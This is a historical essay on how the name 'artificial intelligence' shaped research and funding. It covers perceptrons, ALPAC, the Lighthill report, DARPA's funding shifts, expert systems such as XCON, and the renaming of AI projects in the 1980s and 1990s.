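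The third project was at the Stanford Research Institute, where Charles Rosen's group built Minos, the largest of the early machines, with 6,600 adjustable weights. The US Army paid for most of it. In one test, the group trained Minos on 75 images of map symbols. After 75 passes through the set, it still made about five mistakes per pass, and the test ended because the slide projector broke. By the mid-1960s the money was running out and nobody in the group could train a second layer. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them Lisp, and proposed a mobile robot to ARPA. Rosen said it took at least a year and a half to sell the idea, partly because some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons. The robot, Shakey, planned its movements with symbolic programs, and through this change of direction the neural network group became one of the leading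 centres of AI.

Minsky's arguments had circulated in talks and papers since the late 1950s, so they may have damaged neural network research before *Perceptrons* appeared. Olazaran describes the book as the final push in a controversy that was already going against neural networks. In a later article, Olazaran argues that people read the book's proofs as a verdict on the whole approach because symbolic AI had by then become an established field that its researchers needed to justify.

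This explains why readers took the book to prove more than it did, but it explains less convincingly why the research stopped. Olazaran's method rules out in advance the idea that one side won because its techniques were better. Yet Widrow, Rosen and Nils Nilsson of the Minos group, who had no obvious reason to flatter Minsky, all told Olazaran that they had failed to train more than one layer.

Poor results alone don't end a line of research. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver also disappointed when they applied it to new kinds of problem, but they kept their funding. For ten years from 1964, ARPA provided about three-quarters of American AI funding and concentrated the money and the best computers in a few places. The Minos group did not get a computer for simulations until June 1964, when its project was nearly over. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons, increasingly alone, until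 he died in a sailing accident in 1971.

Citations show the same decline. In a citation analysis that Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières found that work on neural networks was more prominent than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but that researchers cited it much less often in the 1970s and 1980s. This supports the view that the decline began before 1969, although citation counts can't show what caused it.

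### How "artificial intelligence" came to mean symbols

The Dartmouth proposal had included both neuron nets and self-improvement, so the meaning of the name did not force the change. At first, no one claimed that neural networks were a different subject either. When Feigenbaum and Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought* in 1963, they described the work as an opposing school with the same goal. They justified the omission by its results, calling its progress "barely discernible", which was harsh given that Rosenblatt's proof was only three years old.

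Other kinds of learning also became marginal in AI. In 1968 Minsky wrote that researchers had agreed to set aside the problem of how a program acquires knowledge until they better understood how to represent it. Samuel's program had no artificial neurons, but its main subject was learning, which the leaders of AI had now decided to postpone.

By the 1970s, the boundary between AI and pattern recognition had become official. The organisers of the main AI conference, held every two years, decided not to accept papers on pattern recognition in 1973. In the same year Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who had both worked in the Minos group, published a well-known book on the subject. Hart had also helped to invent A*, AI's standard route-finding method, so he could work on both subjects in the same building but no longer present both at the conference. The name clearly had an effect here, since the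 organisers used it to decide which work to consider.

Pattern recognition could survive without AI researchers' approval. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh follows Mendon-Plasek in describing it as a largely separate community, with much of its work done in engineering schools. Newell gave a similar account of neural networks and other "continuous" systems, saying that their supporters ended up in electrical engineering and the AI researchers in computer science. His account fits Widrow, but Rosenblatt moved to a biology department, and Newell was describing a contest that his own side had won.

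The departments probably did more than the name to keep the groups apart. They decided what students learned and who could supervise them, and would have done so under any name. The original split came mainly from results, especially the failure to train networks with several layers, and secondarily from ARPA's money and computers going first to a few people. But once "artificial intelligence" named a conference and a course, a narrow definition of it could outlast the reasons for adopting it. By the 1980s, according to Haigh, AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks, so a student could take an AI course without learning that they had ever been part of the subject.

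## The Lighthill report and the disputed winter of the 1970s

Translation by computer also had its own name and community. American agencies had funded it since the mid-1950s as "mechanical translation" or "machine translation", mostly to help officials and scientists read Russian. By 1964 they wanted outside advice, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. One member, Anthony Oettinger, had written the shopping program at Cambridge and had since worked on translation and lost faith in it.

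ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) held that an agency could support research that was intellectually challenging and relevant to its mission, or research that promised to save money or meet a practical need. Agencies had funded machine translation mostly for practical reasons, so the committee judged it on those grounds and compared the machines with human translators.

Machine translation performed badly, and there was no shortage of translators for it to relieve. According to Hutchins (1996), *ALPAC* reported that one government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver an edited translation, while outside contractors took at least 65. People needed about twice as long to read unedited machine output as a good human translation, and the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper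 for any document with more than 20 readers. The committee defined machine translation as producing useful text without human editing, and concluded that nobody had yet done this for general scientific writing.

Hutchins agrees that the quality was poor but finds one comparison unfair. The committee printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration beside recent output and remarked that the older ones read better. The 1954 system handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the recent systems processed ordinary, unprepared text.

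The committee preferred "machine-aided translation", which included tools such as computer-made glossaries. Pierce also asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for "computational linguistics", so that the report would not end support for that field too. This was more than the government had been spending, which ALPAC put at $20 million over ten years for translation and related subjects. Hutchins thinks only $12 million to $13 million of that went to American translation research. Pierce was willing to fund work on computers and language, but under a name that implied the goal was knowledge rather than a product.

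Most American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a small number of institutions still had projects. Hutchins lists several projects that had ended before the committee reported, and one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975, so the committee was only partly responsible for the decline. ARPA continued to fund AI generously. But six years after the committee's report, the British mathematician James Lighthill counted machine translation as part of AI, and its failure as one of AI's disappointments.

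### "Machine intelligence" at Edinburgh

Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, was a Reader in Surgical Science when he started a small research group in an Edinburgh flat in 1963. Without ready access to a computer, he built a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses, using one matchbox for each state of the game. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) describes it as a very early example of reinforcement learning, in which the result of each game made the machine more or less likely to repeat the moves it had made.

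Michie called his subject "machine intelligence" and wanted to find principles for designing intelligent robots. In 1966 he, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins formed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, who had come from Cambridge, were more interested in using computers to understand the human mind. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, recalls that the three disagreed from the start about the nature and aims of the research. Gregory's group was called the "Bionics Research Laboratory" and Longuet-Higgins's the "Theoretical Section". When Gregory left in 1970, the university turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence, which included Michie's Department of Machine Intelligence.

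The group did good work in spite of this. By 1973 its robot Freddy II could find the parts of a wooden toy in a heap and assemble them. But news of the quarrels had reached the Science Research Council, the main sponsor, and Howe says the council responded by inviting Sir James Lighthill to review the whole field.

### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluid flow, and had no background in AI. He spent about two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it the next year in a volume with replies from other scientists (Lighthill, 1973).

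He divided the field into three categories, conveniently labelled A, B and C.

| Category | Kind of work | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replacing people at specific tasks | Reading print, recognising speech, translating | Clear aims, some respectable results |
| B: bridge activity, chiefly building robots | Imitating human abilities without doing a useful job | Robots with a hand and an eye, chess programs | Unclear aims, very disappointing results |
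| C: computer-based research on the central nervous system | Building models to compare with data on brains and behaviour | Models of the cerebellum, memory and language use | Clear aims, some respectable results |

In the survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill argued that automation belonged with control engineering and computer science, and that models of the nervous system belonged with psychology and neurobiology. The two areas overlapped so little that the council could fund them separately. Only category B could justify treating AI as a single field, and he thought it had failed. He expected automation and nervous-system modelling to move closer to their own fields of application over the next 25 years, breaking the "always fragile unity" of AI.

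Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a program has more facts to combine. Programs avoided it only when their makers supplied detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject. The best chess programs, for example, scored positions with formulas that people had worked out, and the computer contributed mainly speed. They still played no better than a good county club player. Lighthill found the robots worse, since they used a lot of computer time just to tell everyday objects apart against a fairly plain background.

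Lighthill also compared AI with ordinary engineering. A British company had used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system for airliners, and had satisfied the authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. By contrast, he wrote, governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation with very little useful result, citing the 1966 American review as proof. Machine translation had never depended on AI laboratories for its funding or name, but its poor results now counted against them because Lighthill's category A was broad enough to include it.

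Lighthill was harsh partly because researchers kept making ambitious promises. In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s or exceed human intelligence by 2000.

The hardest case for Lighthill was a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT. It discussed a simulated table of coloured blocks in ordinary English, carried out commands to stack them, and asked about commands that were ambiguous or impossible. Lighthill admired it and acknowledged that it had revived many researchers' belief in a unified field. But he assigned its benefit to category C because he thought it contributed mainly to the psychology of language. Category B would inevitably look empty if its successes were credited to other categories in this way.

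### What else "B" could stand for

In his reply to Lighthill, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland kept the lettered categories but made "B" stand for "basic research" instead of "bridge". He said that the work was the same and only the connotation was different. A bridge is useful only for what it connects, whereas basic research can have its own aims, in this case to find the general mechanisms that make intelligent behaviour possible. Sutherland also objected that Winograd had built on ten years of earlier work in category B.

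Michie suggested the name "intelligence theory". He compared a robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers use to test ideas. He argued that the science of aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft design with the study of bird flight. He admitted that the equivalent science for AI was still primitive. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work without asking for their opinions, and had not asked to see the robots when he visited Edinburgh.

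McCarthy argued in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main activity, the study of information and problem solving for their own sake. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study looking ahead without studying brains or developing products. He also had a good answer about the airliners, whose landing system relied on radio signals and a straight, clear runway. A machine that had to find and land on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI.

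These replies show that Lighthill had simply assumed his most important premise, that category B could be worth supporting only for what it gave to A and C. But a field with aims of its own still needs results, and on this point the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham sided with Lighthill. Needham asked whether there were any general principles of heuristic search. He could offer one example, a theorem about the A* route-finding method, and did not think there were many more. The theorem says that if the method's estimate of the remaining distance is never too high, the first complete route it selects is the shortest. This is because every unfinished path has an estimated total at least as long as that route, and its true total can't be less than the estimate. The theorem holds for any network with distances, whatever the application.

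He was also the bluntest about the name, calling artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a very mixed bunch of activities. He thought the term was too indefinite for a coherent policy, and didn't want the council to refuse money to everything under the label or to give it all special treatment. Longuet-Higgins, who mostly agreed with Lighthill, proposed "cognitive science" for the parts that could explain human thought and perception.

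The argument then continued on television. In *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy recalled asking Lighthill in a BBC debate why AI researchers should give up after 20 years when physicists had not mastered turbulence in 100. Lighthill answered that the physicists should give up on turbulence. The BBC left this out of the broadcast, and McCarthy wondered whether Lighthill had meant it.

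### Why the council asked for a report

Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council had given him a preliminary steer, although the report was supposed to be independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong and mentions the council's worries about cost. Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, goes further and says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

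Lighthill could have been steered and still have written what he believed. Agar finds that throughout his career he thought the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He had delayed a 1952 paper by sixteen months to rewrite it for designers of aircraft engines. This view made him unlikely to favour a robot that assembled toys. Yet Michie had practical interests too, and in 1969 he and Howe had set up a company to sell the group's programming language, POP-2.

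Money probably made the matter more urgent. Michie argued that British researchers had to import American computers to keep up. Sutherland wanted to support the field but advised against immediately spending a large sum on it, such as £1 million.

Michie may even have supplied the categories Lighthill used to criticize the field. In a 1965 survey for the same council, he had drawn the field as a dumb-bell. One end, labelled A, was advanced computer science and automation, and the other, labelled C, was computer-based research on the nervous system. The bar between them was a "bridge" with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have based his categories on this drawing, directly or indirectly.

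Lighthill's criticism of the name gave the council a general reason for a decision about one troubled laboratory. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill was pleased that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while "Michie moved to the sidelines". He was judging his own success, but his account is consistent with the university's reorganisation in 1974. The university replaced the school with a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which used the name Lighthill had criticised, and put Michie in a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, which used Michie's own name for the subject.

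Howe writes that British academics suffered a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted a decade. Williams and colleagues report that the new department had only four academic staff by 1979. This figure slightly exaggerates the loss, because two leading researchers moved to computer science that year and carried on working. British AI was plainly short of money and posts, but work continued. The department started undergraduate courses and developed a widely used version of Prolog, a logic-based programming language.

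### What changed at DARPA

Lighthill thought that scientists with military funding tended to avoid public disagreement because they hoped to increase the total funding for everyone. ARPA had given AI researchers little reason to argue. According to Haigh, it funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review or any commitment to deliver something specific.

Congress had begun to change this before Lighthill started work. Haigh dates the law tying Pentagon research to military functions to 1973, but Congress first passed it in November 1969, as the Mansfield Amendment in the defence authorisation act, so it can't have been a reaction to Lighthill's 1973 report. Congress loosened the wording in 1970, but officials had learned to expect questions. ARPA became DARPA in March 1972, adding "Defense" to its name. Haigh attributes the law to worries during the Vietnam War that the military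 had too much power over university research. Those worries had little to do with whether AI worked.

The effects on AI came gradually. ARPA stopped paying for Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute's mobile robot, in 1972. In 1971 it had begun a five-year programme on speech understanding, at about $3 million a year, that aimed to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary. Harpy, a system built at Newell and Simon's university, by then called Carnegie Mellon, reached that target in 1976, but DARPA did not fund the follow-up that researchers had expected. George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975, wanted to know what each project would do for the military and how anyone would measure its success.

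These decisions hurt, but DARPA did not abandon AI. It moved money from open-ended research towards projects with a stated military use. Lighthill's report may have encouraged the American sceptics, and some histories say it did. Haigh considers it unclear how, or whether, an attack on one controversial British laboratory could have set off an international collapse.

### Was there a winter?

The phrase "AI winter" came into use in the 1980s, and later writers applied it to the period from about 1974 to 1980. The case for calling those years a winter rests on Edinburgh's losses, the end of Shakey and the speech programme, and the memories of people who had to justify grants they had once received informally. Haigh points out that researchers at the leading laboratories felt any slowdown most and were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs.

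He looked for evidence about everyone else. SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500. Its membership grew about 23 per cent a year in the supposed winter, compared with about 19 per cent in the four years before it. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The main AI conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977.

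Haigh also used Google's Ngram viewer, which counts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. "Artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, while references to cybernetics and automata fell sharply. Use of "artificial intelligence" paused in its growth only once, in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age.

Neither SIGART membership nor the book counts measure funding. Anyone interested in AI could join SIGART by subscribing, and its bulletin reported that many of the people interested in AI worked in other fields. Growth in membership also doesn't show that funding kept pace. If total funding had stayed the same from 1973 to 1978, the amount per SIGART member would have fallen by nearly two-thirds. The book counts are even weaker evidence of funding, because they include attacks on artificial intelligence as well as praise,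 and several critics published books in these years.

The figures still make it hard to argue that the name had become an embarrassment, and they are strong evidence against a general loss of interest, which is half of what people usually mean by an AI winter. The other half is a loss of funding. The evidence shows serious losses in Britain and at some of DARPA's favourite laboratories, but only yearly totals from all the funders could show whether support for AI as a whole fell, and Haigh doesn't give them. "Winter" therefore seems too strong a word for the 1970s, except perhaps in Britain.

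### Names inside the programs

McCarthy did not think Lighthill's mistakes excused the field. He wrote that much AI research suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and announces it without explaining how the program works. His example was SIGART's newsletter, which printed the scores of computer chess games as though the programs were human players whose workings could not be inspected. He also criticised colleagues who invented a general scheme for solving problems and then published predictions of what computers would achieve with it and when. He named Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver and the MIT programming language Planner as examples of such schemes. He judged AI "only moderately successful" so far.

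Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about names such as "UNDERSTAND" appeared in the same newsletter. McDermott, then at MIT, criticized some of the same targets as McCarthy. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused needless excitement, and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which describes what the program did. The program compared its current position with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for a step that would reduce it.

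McDermott compared the programming language Planner with its successor, Conniver, which he had helped to write. In Planner, the command GOAL made the computer look for a stored fact that matched a pattern and, if it found none, try stored procedures one after another until one worked. Conniver programmers did a similar job with FETCH, which collected the possibilities, and TRY-NEXT, which took the next one. He found programs harder to write with these plainer names, because GOAL had given programmers a feeling of great power that the computer did not have.

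Planner and Conniver also worked differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of their names. Conniver let a program examine why a procedure had failed before choosing another, while Planner made that difficult. The General Problem Solver and Planner both had names McDermott disliked and forecasts McCarthy regretted. But McCarthy blamed the forecasts on the inventors' belief that a single scheme could handle any problem, which they could have held even if their programs had meaningless names like G0034.

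## Expert systems and the renaming of AI projects, 1980 to 2000

By the late 1970s many AI researchers had stopped looking for one scheme that could handle any problem and had come to think that a program needs detailed knowledge of its subject more than a powerful general method of reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum, Simon's former student and a co-editor of *Computers and Thought*, built his career at Stanford on this idea. His group, the Heuristic Programming Project, wrote Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. Such programs became known as expert systems. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that people in the 1980s often promoted this name as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence".

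### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its rules separate from the inference engine, the program that applies them. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A working memory holds the facts of the current case, and the engine looks for rules whose conditions match those facts. When it finds one, it carries out the rule's action. This changes the facts, so other rules may now match, and the engine looks again.

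Suppose a computer maker wants to check its customers' orders, and an engineer writes three rules:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free slot, add an empty cabinet.

A customer orders a disk drive and one cabinet, but other parts already fill the cabinet. At first only rule 1 matches, so the engine adds a controller. The cabinet has no room for it, so rule 3 now matches and the engine adds an empty cabinet. Then rule 2 matches, and the engine puts the controller in the new cabinet. No other rule matches, so the engine stops. It used the rules in the order 1, 3, 2, which nobody had specified. It can also list the rules it used, so a specialist who disagrees with the result can see where the engine went wrong.

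To produce the rules, "knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, wrote down candidates, tried them on test cases and went back to the specialists about the mistakes. Feigenbaum's group also took the medical rules out of Mycin and kept the engine, which they called Emycin. Anyone could load rules for another subject into it.

### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had the problem in the example on a much larger scale. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 computer had about 90 components, and customers often chose parts that didn't work together or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which held up production. According to Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, many attempts to automate the job had failed, so DEC was willing to try something new.

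John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, a different person from Drew McDermott, began work on a program for configuring DEC's computers in December 1978. According to *R1* (John McDermott, 1980), he spent five or six days learning the basics from DEC's staff, read two manuals several times, and wrote a first version with fewer than 200 configuration rules. It handled the simplest orders but made many mistakes on the others. He then spent four months asking specialists to find its mistakes, and corrected each one by changing a rule or splitting it in two. By June 1980 the program had 772 rules, of which 480 were about configuration and the rest were more general. He called the program R1, but it became better known by DEC's name, XCON.

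One of the program's rules dealt with disk drives that can be connected to two controllers. If such a drive was unassigned and two controllers of the right type had no devices yet, the program assigned the drive to both.

On average, three different XCON rules could follow any given rule. Exploring every possibility would mean checking 59,049 sequences after ten steps, and XCON needed about a thousand steps for each order. It avoided this search because its rules had conditions detailed enough to identify an acceptable next step nearly every time. It had to try alternatives only when arranging certain modules in sequence. The Logic Theorist had used rules of thumb to narrow its search, whereas XCON's specialist knowledge made most searching unnecessary.

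In late 1979 six experts checked the R1/XCON program's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found 12 errors in its knowledge. McDermott corrected the rules and reran the orders, and the program got them all right. This is weak evidence because he had used the same orders to correct the program. Its later record is more convincing. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, at 95 to 98 per cent accuracy.

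DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University gives a figure of $25 million for XCON alone. The second system may account for some of the difference, but both figures depend on a guess about what DEC would have spent without the programs.

Keeping XCON up to date was harder than DEC had expected. Most of the engineers who took it over were not AI specialists, and none knew the language it was written in. Polit reports that they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage alone. The program had about 1,000 rules by then and later grew to 2,500. Wright (1993) cites estimates of as many as 6,000 rules, and DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the program's product knowledge changed every year.

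The three-rule example shows why new products caused trouble. If the company starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 will add a second controller that the customer doesn't need. Somebody has to add a condition to rule 1, then check that no other rule depended on the old version. This takes a minute with three rules, but it's a full-time job for a team when there are thousands.

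By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even if each of them cost $200,000 a year, which is probably too high for the time, the total would be under $12 million. So XCON was probably still a good investment for DEC, which sold complicated machines in large numbers. Other companies that had bought software to automate expertise also had to hire experts to maintain it, but Haigh argues that few could afford a team like DEC's, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

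Other expert systems may never have gone into operation. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, described theirs as one of very few rule-based systems ever to do so. They had some reason to stress how rare this was, but they were writing near the height of the boom.

Donald Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, blamed the interviews themselves, because people often can't describe their own skills. He gave the example of a skilled typist, who can type the alphabet in seconds but takes several minutes, and makes mistakes, when filling in the letters on a diagram of a blank keyboard. He wrote that all the profitable AI companies he knew of used programs that worked out rules from experts' recorded decisions. Michie had worked on this method himself, so he was hardly neutral, but his objection applies to any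 system built by asking experts what they knew.

### Was "expert system" a modest name?

Feigenbaum defined an expert system as "an intelligent computer program" that uses knowledge and inference to solve problems hard enough to require significant human expertise (quoted in a survey by the National Bureau of Standards, 1982). He kept the idea of intelligence but limited it to one kind of problem. A buyer could check whether a program configured computers as well as DEC's staff did, but nobody could say when a machine had achieved artificial intelligence in general.

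The name "expert system" implied that a program could do only a narrow range of tasks, but could do them as well as an expert. Some users preferred "knowledge-based system" because it avoided the second implication.

Some people did not even realize that expert systems were limited in scope. In 1984 Roger Schank, who led AI research at Yale, told a humorous story about a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park just for expert-system companies. The developer thought it was terrific that a computer could hold everything a person knew. When Schank replied that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer said, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

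Researchers also found new money under the new name. When ARPA stopped funding Shakey, Peter Hart, a co-inventor of A*, turned to expert systems and became known for Prospector, a program for geologists. He then ran an AI laboratory for the oil services company Schlumberger, and in 1983 he and Richard Duda, his co-author on pattern recognition, started an expert-system company. Hart later recalled that a new company seemed to appear every week.

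### Three governments name their programmes

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982. The name followed four earlier generations of computer hardware, which used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with very many components. It suited a plan to build machines that ran many operations in parallel and were programmed in logic. There is no good evidence that the ministry was avoiding the term "artificial intelligence", and foreigners readily recognised the project as AI. Polit wrote that the Japanese had made AI the focus of the project. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's 1983 book about it had both "Artificial Intelligence" and "Japan's Computer Challenge to the World" in its subtitle. Feigenbaum used the supposed threat to campaign for massive American spending on expert systems.

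DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme the same year. The website AIWS puts the total cost at about $1 billion. DARPA promised Congress direct military applications, and "strategic computing" was a good name for selling those. But its officials don't seem to have hidden that the research was AI. In 1984 Ron Ohlander of DARPA talked openly about the agency's AI work. He also said that the Navy had set up an AI laboratory, the Army planned to support one at a university, and the Air Force was organising an AI consortium.

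Britain is the only case where people with first-hand knowledge say the term "AI" was avoided deliberately. The Alvey programme was named after John Alvey, the telecommunications executive who led the inquiry behind it. In February 1983 a minister, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that the inquiry proposed £350 million of spending by government and industry (Hansard, 1983). When the government accepted the plan in April, its statement in Hansard described research in "advanced information technology" and stressed the threat from overseas competition. The programme covered software engineering, microchips and human-computer interaction as well as AI, so this broad title is not a sign of evasion. But the AI part was called "intelligent knowledge-based systems", or IKBS.

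Luke Georghiou (2018), in *To every thing there is a season*, calls IKBS "a deliberately coined synonym for AI". Georghiou, who spent seven years evaluating the Alvey programme, says leading AI academics invented the name to avoid association with both the Lighthill report and the looser label "expert systems". Michie agrees about Lighthill but blames Alvey officials and academic advisers from outside AI, who he wrote launched the programme in "scrupulous avoidance" of the term AI.

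Both accounts are later recollections, and Michie had lost his laboratory after the Lighthill report. The dates fit Georghiou's version slightly better. *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (Sparck Jones, 1984) traces the first proposals to a subcommittee of the Science and Engineering Research Council in May 1982, four months before the Alvey committee made similar but larger ones. If the subcommittee already used the phrase, the Alvey officials adopted it rather than invented it. The motive is fairly credible because Michie and Georghiou were both well placed and agree on it, even though they disagree about who was responsible for the name.

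Michie thought the choice of name had also affected the research. He wrote that planning could be justified as operations research and that logic programming didn't need AI to justify it. Machine learning had no such alternative justification, and he said the programme could not easily include it. This fits Georghiou's list of the main IKBS topics: knowledge-based systems, vision, speech and language, and logic programming. But Michie blamed Lighthill's hostility to work that connected computing with the study of the mind, and that hostility could have kept machine learning out under any name. The programme included vision and speech, though neither obviously belongs under "knowledge-based systems", so the name can't have been a very strict limit.

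AI did well in Britain when disguised as "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS). *Contemporary Cybernetics* reports that the consultant Erik Arnold, who evaluated the IKBS programme, judged it a big success in reviving the subject. The commercial results were poorer. Georghiou writes that few firms were willing or able to use the research, and that one project had to use a British computer instead of an American one, a choice somebody compared to driving a Trabant instead of a Ferrari. John Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that a later committee wanted $1.5 billion to build on Alvey.

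### The panel on the "dark ages"

In 1984, with money coming in from all these directions, Drew McDermott, by then at Yale, opened a panel discussion at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of that discussion. McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse when its self-driving vehicles failed, Japan's government would get out of computing, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He said some people called this the "AI winter".

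He did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". He wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

The panellists disagreed about what disappointed customers would do. Schank thought they would turn against AI. He said companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read one book, and when those groups failed, company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense. John McDermott expected customers to become better informed. He said a program that fell short of somebody's wildest dreams could still be useful, and people with a useful program would want more. But when somebody in the audience asked him to name successful expert systems other than his own, he listed several and admitted he didn't know how much their owners used them.

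B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State expected an "AI dusk" and thought the field might be better off if the commercial work split away. He estimated that AI made up about 10 per cent of a useful program.

The renaming had already begun. A man from one of America's 50 largest companies mentioned its four-person AI group. Schank worried that its members might not know anything about AI, and said he would be more comfortable if the man called them smart programmers working on hard problems. The man replied that they were already changing the name from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" and said, "We're trying to drop the term 'AI.'" He called this managing expectations. He wanted his employer to judge the group by a standard it could meet. The company was still investing, and he wasn't covering up a failure.

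Schank's own company sold educational software based on ideas from AI research, but he insisted that the programs contained no AI. He wanted to keep the name for the scientific study of intelligence. So at least one leading AI researcher wanted businesses to use the term more sparingly during the boom, to protect the field rather than escape it. A mathematician in the audience gave more familiar advice, that AI researchers could call themselves computer scientists if the jobs disappeared, and mathematicians if that failed.

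### What collapsed

Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described". That is broadly true of the companies. The market for expert-system software shrank, investors stopped funding start-ups, and groups inside large firms could no longer count on an association with AI to win them resources.

The government programmes fit the description less well. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, after disappointing results and amid budget cuts. Its leaders then quietly moved the money towards high-performance computing. But the agency's speech recognition work had gone well, and a group it had funded at Carnegie Mellon laid foundations for later self-driving cars. Japan's project ran to the end, when some considered it a failure and others thought it was ahead of its time.

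Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply to a low in about 1999, and did not recover fully until the early 2010s. The fall began before DARPA dropped its vehicle project, so that decision can't have started it. The fall also probably makes the loss of research look worse than it was, because many of the people who stopped coming when the start-ups failed had never been researchers. By 1984 the main conference had become partly a trade show, and Schank had complained that it was a "show for all the venture capitalists".

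Universities changed much less as the name AI lost its appeal to investors. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors left for other parts of computer science in large numbers, although grants became harder to get. In 1988 a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computer science. Three years later, the association's model curriculum recommended nine hours of lectures on them for every student, whereas AI had been an advanced elective twenty years earlier.

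### Where the work went

The expert system is the clearest case of renaming after the crash. Haigh writes that in the 1980s people used "expert system" for almost anything that automated a complex process with coded rules. In the 1990s companies sold the same basic idea as "business logic". For example, a bank might require a second signature on loans above a certain size and keep that rule separate from the rest of its software so that staff could change it easily. Such rules also became central to network security, where a program might block a connection that matches a known pattern of attack.

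The new name also reflected a change in what the programs had to do. A program that applies a company's own policy doesn't have to match a human expert. The company can state the rule itself instead of extracting it from a specialist who may not be able to explain it. Customers kept using the part of the technology that worked, without the promise of matching an expert that had caused trouble.

"Data mining" and "informatics" also became common names in the 1990s, but both fields drew heavily on databases and statistics, so a project with one of these names wasn't necessarily a renamed AI project. It also isn't clear how many AI researchers renamed their work because they were afraid of the old term. The frankest statement, from the man with the four-person group, dates from the boom. Most research on neural networks and statistical methods also went on under other names, but much of it had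 never belonged to mainstream AI.

### Two awkward facts

The decline of "expert systems" suggests that the name "artificial intelligence" was not the main problem, since the more modest name should otherwise have survived better. In Google's collection of books, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" at its peak in the late 1980s. Both phrases then fell steeply, and Haigh finds that "expert systems" fell faster. By 2010, writers used "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

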